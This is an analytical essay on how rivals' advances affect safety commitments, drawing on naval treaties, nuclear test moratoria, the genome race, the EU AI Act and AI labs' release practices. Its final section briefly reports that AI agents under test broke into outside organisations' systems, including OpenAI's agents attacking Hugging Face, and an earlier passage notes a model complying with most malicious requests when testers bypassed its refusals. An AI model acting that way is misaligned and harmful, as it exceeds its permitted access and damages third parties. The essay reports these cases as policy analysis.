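A rival gives Alder less reason to delay a release but can give it more reason to start on a safeguard. In the earlier safeguard example, Alder could spend 100 on a full safeguard now, 20 on readiness now and 90 later, or 250 on an emergency build. Here, Birch's release is the capability jump that makes the safeguard necessary. If Birch's release arrives at rate h per year, the chance of a release within a year is 1 − e⁻ʰ.

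| h | Release threshold if second place is worthless | Chance of a jump within a year | Cheapest plan if delay costs nothing | Cheapest plan if each month of delay costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 10% | No preparation | Readiness first |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 39% | Readiness first | Full safeguard now |

A rise in h lowers Alder's threshold for a release and also leads it to choose a more thorough plan for the safeguard. A company that cites competition as a reason to release sooner should therefore also spend earlier on protection. If it brings forward only the release, it is probably using competition as an excuse.

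This holds only for safeguards that are still useful after Birch's release. A filter against hacking requests loses most of its benefit, as in the hospital example. Monitoring of Alder's own AI agents and security against theft keep more of their benefit, because they address dangers that come from Alder's model. Helping hospitals fix their software becomes more valuable, since it protects them against both models.

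Better safeguards may also encourage developers to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs keep their original speed. But the labs respond by putting more of their computing power into capabilities, which raises the risk to 66%. This cancels about a quarter of the improvement, so preparation is still well worthwhile.

### Does a careful developer have to stay at the frontier?

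Amodei calls the pressure that a careful leader puts on its rivals a "Race to the Top". To increase it, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He adds that a company that is behind can also exert this pressure, though less powerfully.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices. He considers this a bad trade-off because he finds even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, and he notes that a company can set an example from second or joint first place. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that when developers hurry, safety researchers have less time to work with models at each level of capability.

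A player's belief that it is more careful than its rival can be dangerous. In Tan's model, a player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra incentive to go first, equal to D times the difference between the chances of success it assigns to itself and to its rival. If Alder puts its own chance at 80% and Birch's at 78%, and D is 1,000, Alder's threshold falls from 125 to 100. If D is 10,000, Alder would deploy even an AGI with no commercial value. Birch may also believe that it is the safer player, in which case both would hurry to deploy for the sake of safety.

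Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much good a careful company must do to justify taking part. Adding a third lab raises the risk from 53% to 75%. To offset that increase, the newcomer's influence would have to cut the whole industry's cumulative hazard by about 46%. Hiring conversations alone seem unlikely to achieve that. But the model treats all labs as equally careful, and the required cut would be different in a scenario with lower risk.

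A company could also stay close to the best models without leading or quitting, and there is a good case for doing so. Results on AISI's Zero Energy range suggest that a company that tested its defences only against a model a few months old could badly overrate them.

The case for being first is weaker. OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely regarded as the strongest model when Anthropic published its first policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed with similar ones. Anthropic's most visible influence on its rivals' policies therefore came while it was behind. A careful developer that released its models a few months after its rivals would probably keep much of that influence and most of its revenue. It would also stop setting the pace, though its rivals might not slow down in response.

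## What happened to arms treaties and test moratoria when a rival broke ahead?

Governments have faced a version of Alder's problem. Between 1922 and 1963, they limited battleships and nuclear tests, and considered renouncing the hydrogen bomb, knowing that a rival might continue anyway.

### Battleships, 1922 to 1938

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited new battleships built by the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Two later treaties, both signed in London, added an early form of escape clause. These "escalator clauses" let a country exceed its limits if a rival outside the agreement built too much.

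The 1930 treaty limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. France and Italy stayed out of that part. Article 21, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, let a member build more if it thought an outsider's new ships materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, but it didn't need their consent or have to wait. The other two could then expand in proportion, which preserved the balance among the three but meant that one member's concern about an outsider could lead to larger fleets for all of them. For example, if French building had led Britain to add 10% to its 150,000 tons of destroyers, Japan could have added 10,550 tons, even if France was no threat to Japan.

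The United States, Britain and France signed a more careful treaty in 1936, after Japan had left the talks. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* has separate terms for separate surprises:

- Article 4 lowered the limit on guns to 14 inches. It would return to 16 inches automatically unless all five Washington powers had accepted the lower figure by 1 April 1937.
- Article 25 applied if an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits. A member could then exceed them too, as far as it thought its security required. It had to give precise notice and reasons, and consult the others about keeping the departure small. After three months, every member was free to depart unless they had agreed otherwise.
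- Article 26 covered other changes of circumstances, but let a member alter only that year's building programme. Ships that other members built within the limits didn't count as a change, so ordinary competition was no excuse.

Members also had to send each other the main details of every large warship, including its guns, at least four months before starting construction.

The gun clause had a very clear trigger because it depended on whether Japan agreed to the 14-inch limit, not on what Japan was building. *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, a message from US Secretary of State Cordell Hull in early 1937, described a British plan to tell Tokyo that it might soon be the only major naval power opposing the limit. Japan refused to agree on 27 March, according to the 7 April 1937 report in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. The limit rose to 16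 inches on 1 April.

By then Britain could no longer make much use of the change. The historian Matthew Wright explains in a 2018 article for Navy General Board that both navies had considered ships whose four-gun 14-inch turrets could be swapped for three-gun 16-inch turrets during construction. The British rejected this for their King George V class because fitting it within 35,000 tons would have meant giving up other qualities. Instead, they removed two of the planned twelve guns and used the weight saved for armour.

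The Admiralty expected to put 16-inch guns on the three battleships of its 1937 programme. But it had to order the guns by late 1936, months before the treaty settled which limit would apply, and it was short of draftsmen to design the turrets, so it ordered three more ships with 14-inch guns. Money was a smaller obstacle, at least for the guns themselves. The navy minister, Samuel Hoare, put the extra cost of 16-inch guns at about £300,000 for a ship with nine of them, a small part of the price of a battleship, according to Hansard's report of 20 July 1936. Papers Past's *Naval Designs* reported that by 10 March 1937 Hoare had told Parliament that Britain would not change its new ships' guns.

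Admiral William Standley, the head of the US Navy, had approved the North Carolina class with twelve 14-inch guns, on condition that builders could fit 16-inch turrets if the limit rose. The U.S. Naval Institute's *United States* (1937) reprinted a newspaper report of 22 March that the navy had already chosen the larger guns. President Franklin Roosevelt was less eager because he didn't want the United States to be the first to return to 16-inch guns. In June, his government asked the other Washington powers whether they would keep the 14-inch limit anyway, in a cable published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*. Japan would agree only if it could have as many battleships as Britain or the United States. On 10 July, Roosevelt ordered the 16-inch guns.

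The adaptable design let Roosevelt spend three and a half months on diplomacy after the limit had lapsed and still get the ships he wanted. But the designers had planned the armour to stop 14-inch shells, so the finished ships could not safely face guns as powerful as their own. The navy also had to develop the new turret, which an official ordnance history on ibiblio dates from 1937, with the first ones in service in 1941.

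Britain's choice turned out better than its critics feared. Wright notes that the King George V class had good protection against guns larger than its own, and that its 14-inch shells worked well against the German battleships Bismarck and Scharnhorst. The ships were also ready in time, which can matter more than having a better design. The 16-inch ships that should have followed, the Lion class, were still at an early stage when war broke out, and Britain never finished them.

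### The ship nobody measured

The limit on tonnage was harder to adjust, because Article 25 depended on what Japan was building. In Hansard's report of 7 February 1938, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, described "persistent and cumulative reports" of oversized Japanese ships. On 5 February, Britain, France and the United States had told Japan that they would resume their freedom of action unless it gave explicit assurances that the reports were false. Japan refused a week later and also declined to discuss future limits, according to Hansard's report of 14 February. The three governments had no proof, but they treated the refusal as enough reason to start the treaty's procedure.

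Formal talks began on 31 March. According to Wright's account of the treaty for Navy General Board, the Americans wanted a limit of at least 45,000 tons. The British preferred about 40,000, partly because their home dockyards couldn't take a ship more than 110 feet wide. On 30 June, the United States, Britain and France signed a protocol setting the limit at 45,000. According to Hansard's report of 30 June 1938, Britain's navy minister, Duff Cooper, called this the lowest figure they could agree on and said Britain would keep to 40,000 for the time being. France had reportedly decided not to exceed 35,000 unless another European power did.

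The consultation therefore preserved a ceiling that any of them could otherwise have ignored. But Japan's secrecy was only one reason for raising it. The US Navy already wanted faster battleships, and its first sketches for them came to just over 49,000 tons. Even with an escape clause, a party can use a rival's real misconduct to get something it already wanted.

Japan had meanwhile begun building the Yamato in 1937. The ship was 65,000 tons and had 18.1-inch guns, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Heaven Number One*. Wright puts the tonnage above 69,000, whereas Britain and the United States had expected at least 43,000. Even at 65,000 tons, the ship exceeded the new limit by 20,000. In April 1938, when the Yamato had already been under construction for months, Papers Past's *Navy Strength* carried a report from Tokyo that American escalation would compel Japan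 to build bigger ships.

The United States had early warning of the guns' size but later underestimated it. A 1936 American cable, published by the Office of the Historian, passed on a British report that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. To mislead foreigners, the Japanese called the Yamato's guns "special type 40 cm", or about 16 inches. NavWeaps reports that an intercepted message using this name in October 1943 helped persuade the US Navy that the guns were 16-inch. A later American article, *The truth about Japan's "mystery ships"*, still guessed that the ship had 16-inch guns and weighed nearly 45,000 tons.

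*Blinded by the Rising Sun*, a thesis on American intelligence between the wars, finds that the United States misjudged Japanese technology but accurately judged Japan's industry and strategic position. The mistake about technology mattered less than its size suggests, because the United States was planning a long war of attrition, for which industry and strategic position were far more important. In AI, a rival's computing power and staff may likewise predict what it can do next year better than a guess about its unreleased model.

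### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

When the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, no agreement specified how the United States should respond. In July, the CIA had judged mid-1953 to be the most probable date for the first Soviet test. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days, so the government soon knew about the explosion. Several officials and scientists then called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan.

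The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, for advice. In their report of 30 October, all eight members who attended opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They gave a concerted programme a better than even chance of producing one within five years, but objected mainly because it would be a means of killing civilians on a vast scale. They recommended making more nuclear material and more battlefield weapons instead.

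They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six members wanted it never to build the hydrogen bomb, whatever the Soviet Union did. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. Even without inspectors, they argued, the United States would probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, and it already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate.

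Their proposal had a trigger that the United States could observe and a reserve. Its weakness was that only a test would be visible, so a country could do years of secret research and still appear to be keeping the pledge.

President Harry Truman never put the idea to Moscow. On 31 January 1950, he met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for advice. He asked whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, and when they said it could, he decided to go ahead. In March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, Truman approved preparations for production.

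Nobody had a workable design for a hydrogen bomb before 1951, when Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the essential idea. The United States tested a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and a more powerful two-stage bomb in November 1955.

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could have followed the committee's advice at little risk, because it could have caught up quickly after a Soviet test. This assumes it would have kept enough research going to restart work. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, thought Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both could be right, since the pledge might have failed to restrain Moscow without putting the United States at much risk.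 In that case, trying it would have been a low-risk way to find out whether Moscow would hold back.

### The test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

On 22 August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for one year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He was willing to extend the pause a year at a time if the talks made progress and the parties set up a working inspection system. The talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November.

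Eisenhower announced on 7 November that the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would not resume for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing, and the pause lasted almost three years. The condition in the offer allowed Eisenhower to resume testing but did not require it. If it had required him to answer every breach with a test, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

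The terms of the moratorium loosened over time. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to announce it beforehand. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. There was still no inspection system, and France, which had made no commitment, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested two days later. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at roughly 50 megatons. A series like that takes long preparation, but the United States had failed to recognise the preparations. Its monitoring stations could detect large explosions in the atmosphere, but not the work leading up to them.

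The United States tested underground in Nevada on 15 September 1961, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. It didn't test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after that explosion. The delay was partly deliberate, since President John F. Kennedy was reluctant to add to the fallout and had joined Britain in proposing an immediate ban on atmospheric tests. The United States also needed time to assemble ships, aircraft and instruments in the Pacific.

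Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected the idea of staying ready for a sudden resumption of testing. His government had examined this and found it impossible, he said, because the best scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never happen.

In 1963 the United States accepted a partial test ban while staying ready to resume atmospheric tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and let a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on four safeguards: continuing an ambitious programme of underground tests, maintaining modern weapons laboratories, keeping the means to resume atmospheric tests promptly,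 and improving the country's ability to detect violations. President Kennedy accepted them, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Underground testing largely answered Kennedy's own objection about keeping scientists on standby, because it gave them real experiments to do. A developer that pauses releases could similarly keep using its safety staff and security systems on internal models instead of holding them in reserve for an emergency.

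The safeguards had a serious drawback, however. The treaty's supporters won over the military partly by protecting nuclear testing, which many of them had hoped to end. The United States went on to carry out hundreds more tests underground, and the treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to slow weapons development.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

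In August 1958, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The figures described what Soviet industry could build, but politicians and journalists often repeated such numbers as forecasts. American U-2 spy flights had found no large deployment, but they had photographed only part of the country and so couldn't rule one out.

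The United States launched its first successful photographic satellite in August 1960. By September 1961, its intelligence agencies had reduced their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four. The United States already had dozens, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

Washington had no rule requiring it to reconsider its missile programmes if the alarm behind them proved false. Eisenhower had expanded the programmes under pressure, and Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, accelerated them in early 1961. The expansion continued after satellites had disproved the original fear, and eventually produced 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines armed with Polaris missiles. Other motives also kept it going, including rivalry between the armed services and a wish for forces that could survive an attack.

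So the opposite error from the Yamato case also led to a larger arsenal. An AI company that relaxes its safeguards because of a rumoured rival model should have to restore them if the rumour proves false.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Response agreed in advance? | Could others verify the rival's position? | Capacity held ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun limit, 1937 | Yes, an automatic rise to 16 inches | Yes, since only Japan's consent mattered | In the United States, but not in Britain |
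| Tonnage limit, 1938 | A procedure, but no new figure | No, Japan hid the ships' size | Designs only |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | No | Tests, but not research | Laboratories, but no workable design |
| Test moratorium, 1961 | Freedom to resume, but no set response | Large tests, but not preparations | For underground tests only |
| Test ban, 1963 | Withdrawal on three months' notice | Mostly, for the kinds of test it banned | Yes |
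| Missile gap, 1957–61 | No | Not until satellites found the launchers | Yes, several missile programmes |

Advance agreements helped most when they specified a limit as well as an exit. In 1937 the gun limit rose by two inches and no further. In 1950 and 1961, the only question left was whether to go ahead, and the president and his advisers had to decide under pressure.

The best triggers were acts that a rival could not hide, such as refusing to sign a treaty or exploding a large bomb in the open air. Triggers based on hidden work failed or forced governments to act on suspicion. For an AI commitment, a rival's public release or its refusal to allow an outside test would be a much safer trigger than an estimate of what the rival has in its laboratory.

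The effect of holding capacity in reserve was clearest in 1937, when the United States and Britain faced the same treaty and the same Japanese refusal, but only the United States could change its guns. The comparison is imperfect because Britain also had different factories and dockyards and needed ships more urgently. In the missile gap, by contrast, reserve capacity made it easy to overreact, because production lines were already running.

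Four cases can't show how often such terms work. They are famous largely because something went wrong, so they leave out agreements that lasted because no rival tested them. Three of the four mainly concern the United States during one period of the Cold War, and we can't know how 1950 would have gone with a pledge in place. The parties were also states with armies and spies, which could survive falling behind for a year more easily than a company with impatient investors.

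Their timetables were also much slower than those of AI development. Article 25 of the 1936 treaty allowed three months for consultation, and the ships took about four years to build. At their recent pace, AI developers would set one or two new capability records in those three months.

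## How did research programmes, companies and lawmakers respond to a competitor's surprise?

The naval treaties gave governments months to respond to a rival. Civilian organisations have often had to revise their plans while work was under way, and they have changed some parts much more readily than others.

### A rival for the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded international effort to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. It began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. By May 1998, scientists had read about 3% of the letters. On 9 May, the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer and the geneticist Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera Genomics, to read nearly all of them within three years. *Perkin-Elmer, Dr. Craig Venter, and TIGR Announce Formation of New Genomics Company* (1998) promised a capacity greater than the world's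 total output at the time. *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* (1998), in the public project's newsletter, *Human Genome News*, put the cost at $300 million. Celera planned to release data every three months and seek intellectual-property protection for 100 to 300 regions.

The public project had promised to share its data much faster. At a 1996 meeting in Bermuda, its leaders agreed that large laboratories should put new sequence online quickly, preferably every day. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces this rule to biologists studying a small worm, who shared early results to catch errors and coordinate their work. In the human project, the rule also made raw sequence harder to patent.

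That same month, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity that paid for much of the work, committed about $200 million, according to the Financial Times' *Rival strategies race to unravel genetic code* (1998). In 1999, the project concentrated its sequencing in five large centres. It also adopted the same new machines as Celera, which Celera's parent company made.

The project's leaders then changed the timetable twice in six months:

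| Plan | Working draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2005 |
| October 1998 | At least 90% of the genome by the end of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 | At least 90% by spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |
| What happened | Fragments covering 97% in June 2000 | April 2003 |

The working draft was a new product, which the 1998 plan required to be at least 99% accurate, compared with 99.99% for the finished sequence. Over three billion letters, those standards allow up to 30 million and 300,000 errors respectively. The Sanger Centre's *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000* (1999) announced funding to meet the 1999 date, with £48 million for the British share of the work over the next year and more than $80 million for three American centres.

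The draft turned out better than planned. *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000), from the US government's genome institute (NHGRI), reported an average accuracy of 99.9%, with 24% of the genome already finished. The laboratories had produced more than 60% of the sequence in the previous six months. Celera announced its own first assembly the same day because an official at the US Department of Energy had negotiated a tie.

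### Why the data rule survived

The leaders changed the dates and accepted a rougher first version, but they kept the rule on releasing data. Keeping it put them at a disadvantage, because Celera could download and use what they released. John Sulston, who had led the British effort, said Celera could not have produced its version without the public data, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Dispute over human genome data*.

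The rule held partly because two funders, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, together paid for 90% of the human sequencing and could enforce it. In 1997, when Germany planned to give its companies early access to German data, American officials warned that this would put its programme outside the project. Germany dropped the restriction for its sequencing laboratories within a year. Morgan (2011), recalling his time at the Wellcome Trust in *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, writes that laboratories had to accept the principles to remain members. In 1998, officials at the Department of Energy considered a partnership with Celera, but Maxson Jones and colleagues report that the idea faded once Wellcome's leaders found out.

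Celera's arrival also gave the project a new reason to keep the rule. Unlike Alder's filter, free data became more valuable because of what the rival planned to sell. Some people were calling on Congress to stop paying for work that a company would do sooner. At a hearing in June 1998, Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, argued that Celera's plan for quarterly release was weaker than daily release and that the company might abandon it. Celera never released its data quarterly, and most users needed an expensive subscription to see more than a small part.

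It is harder to tell how much it helped that the project could change its timetable while keeping its data rule fixed. The project's leaders credited the earlier draft to efficient sequencing in the pilot phase, while some researchers credited the race, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule*. New machines and extra money would have sped up the work under any data policy. But keeping the timetable separate from the data rule probably explains how the project could respond to Celera without giving up the rule that distinguished it from Celera.

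The genome institute stated in 2000 that every participant had followed the daily release policy, but in 1997 some centres were releasing data as rarely as once a quarter. Still, the difference from Celera's approach mattered to other scientists. Maxson Jones and colleagues cite work by the economist Heidi Williams, who found 20–30% more scientific citations for genes released under the Bermuda rule than for those under Celera's restrictions, with similar gains in diagnostic tests.

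### How ChatGPT changed the EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI by use. It banned a few practices and set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess loans. A general-purpose model fitted this scheme badly because its developer doesn't sell it for any one use.

EU governments began drafting text on general-purpose AI for the AI Act in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and agreed their position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released the chatbot. They left much of the detail to later rules. ChatGPT's success then made the matter urgent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties directly on the developers of such models. In November, France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties and preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers. Negotiators compromised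 in December, and the EU published the law on 12 July 2024.

Under the compromise, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

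The drafters expected that threshold to become outdated, so Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary, for example if better algorithms achieve the same capabilities with less computing. The Commission can do this without a new law, although Parliament or the member governments can block the change. It can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it shouldn't be classified that way. Very few known models exceeded the threshold at the time of the compromise. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30.

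The older part of the law had a different problem. Companies were to follow technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, but the European standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025 and an extension to August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay (Euronews, 2025). It wanted the rules to start once the standards were ready, or on a final date if they were not. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead.

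The amendment postponed the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The governments gave their final approval on 29 June 2026 (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, 2026), six days before the original rules would have applied. Until then, companies had to prepare for a deadline that would probably be postponed.

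The EU presented the change as a help to European competitiveness, but delays in writing the standards, themselves a safeguard, were also an obstacle, so the change wasn't simply a retreat from a foreign competitor. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that Brussels mostly gave itself more time, because it left in place what she considers excessive demands on high-risk systems. People who think those demands are reasonable can share part of her complaint, since a delay is useful only if somebody finishes the standards. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of them.

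The chapter on general-purpose models, a later addition, kept to its timetable better. It began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce it a year later. For these models, the Commission relied on a code of practice, which experts could write faster than formal standards. The code still came out more than two months late, in July 2025, and following it doesn't give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that following a formal standard would.

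### Faster chatbots, shorter tests

When ChatGPT appeared, Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but hadn't made it widely available. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to move more cautiously than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. On 21 December, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reassigned teams to AI products. A month later, the newspaper described an internal presentation that proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept and to create a "green lane" for faster reviews.

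Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, calling it an experiment. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former employees and reported that Jen Gennai, who led the safety reviewers, had overruled their finding that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai answered that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with more safeguards. On either account, the reviewers had no power to stop the launch.

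OpenAI's testing times seem to have shrunk as competition grew. The company reported spending six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. It launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a week. The company denied cutting corners but admitted the launch was stressful for its teams.

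In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI's staff and outside groups now had only days for tests that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that testers had found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. METR gave some on-the-record evidence that month, writing that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time.

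Automation can shorten testing without making it worse, since software can repeat in an hour what once took people a week. But it helps least with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for, which are the kind the GPT-4 tester described. The reports don't show whether OpenAI missed anything important, but they make it likely that OpenAI limited its testing to meet a release date, when it should have chosen the date based on how long testing needed to take.

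Safety reports also arrived late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its first safety document for the model until about three weeks later. The company had called the March version experimental. As with Bard, that label let Google release a product to a very large public while treating it as unfinished.

In December 2025, it was OpenAI's turn to respond to Google. Google had released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and on 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. According to press accounts of the memo, he postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December along with a safety report. Fidji Simo, who ran its products, said the code red had helped but wasn't the reason for the release date. None of this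 shows that OpenAI cut its safety tests. The reported delays were to other products, which a company under pressure should postpone before it cuts safety testing.

### DeepSeek and the price of a strong model

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of words), compared with OpenAI's $60. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared developers would need far fewer chips.

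Much of the alarm came from a figure of $5.6 million for training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek's own paper had explained that this was 2.788 million hours of chip time multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and that it left out earlier research and experiments. In September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000. That figure also covers only the training, not staff or the purchase of chips.

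Amodei argued at the time that V3 was roughly in line with the existing fall in costs, and that it matched American models seven to ten months older. He had an interest in that conclusion, since his company competes with DeepSeek. But later spending is consistent with it, because cheaper training didn't reduce the big developers' demand for computing power. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced two weeks after R1 that it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, and it spent about $91 billion.

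R1 was a bigger shock to rules that use computing power as a trigger. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number that the model uses) and each token of training text. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is a third of the AI Act's threshold, and the extra training for R1 added comparatively little. R1 therefore fell outside the automatic presumption of systemic risk, even though it had just upset the world's stock markets. The Commission can still designate such models based on their abilities, but someone has to notice the model and the Commission has to decide to designate it.

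R1's safeguards were also weak. In September 2025, a US government testing centre found that a later version complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its refusals, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

Altman publicly welcomed the competition and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI had announced in December that it was aiming to launch o3-mini by the end of January, and it did so on 31 January, so the launch date alone doesn't show that the company was responding to its rival.

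### Who could hold a rule in place

Organisations changed their dates most readily, and then the standard they expected of a first version. The genome project changed its standard openly by defining a working draft and keeping a separate target for the finished sequence. Google similarly labelled Bard an "experiment", but set no public standard that Bard had to meet before it stopped being one.

Rules about conduct lasted best when somebody outside the team under pressure could enforce them. The Wellcome Trust was especially useful because Congress could not cut its budget. In the EU, the high-risk deadlines could not move until Parliament and the member governments agreed. They did agree, which shows that a law can still be delayed, but the change took eight months and happened in public. Reviewers at Google and OpenAI had no comparable power over a launch, and neither company had published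 a minimum testing time. If OpenAI did cut its tests from months to days, it broke no public promise, and outsiders learned of it only because people talked to journalists.

The genome project is an encouraging precedent for promises that a developer can keep while still competing, such as reporting incidents or giving outside testers access. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would keep a promise to pause, because releasing data every day never required the project to stop sequencing while Celera carried on.

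## Did AI companies keep their safety commitments under pressure in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, by weeks rather than months. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI followed the rule it had written for its most dangerous models. Anthropic's policy has required less of it since February, and it took most of its steps voluntarily. Both companies were mainly reacting to their own models, so their conduct is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a rival's sudden advance.

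### A model held back, and a rival sixteen days behind

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because of its skill at hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched that skill sixteen days later. After that, Anthropic's restraint may have protected the world less, as in the hospital example, while still costing the company sales. Anthropic still waited until June to put a model of that class on general sale, at least five weeks after OpenAI had caught up. According to The Next Web's timeline, Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown before that release.

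This is the closest either company came in 2026 to keeping a safety measure in place after a rival's release. But the decision applied to only one model, and Anthropic had not committed to it in advance.

On 12 June, the US government told Anthropic to restrict its most powerful models to US nationals. According to *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026), the order also covered Anthropic's own employees, many of whom are foreign. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported Anthropic's objection that rival systems, including OpenAI's, had the same capability. That may well have been true, but Alder and Birch could each make the same objection about the other. In April and May, Anthropic had held its model back even though a comparable one was on sale.

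### OpenAI reaches its "Critical" threshold

During the summer, AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were testing broke into outside organisations' systems. In the most notable case, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then immediately stopped research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed them one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

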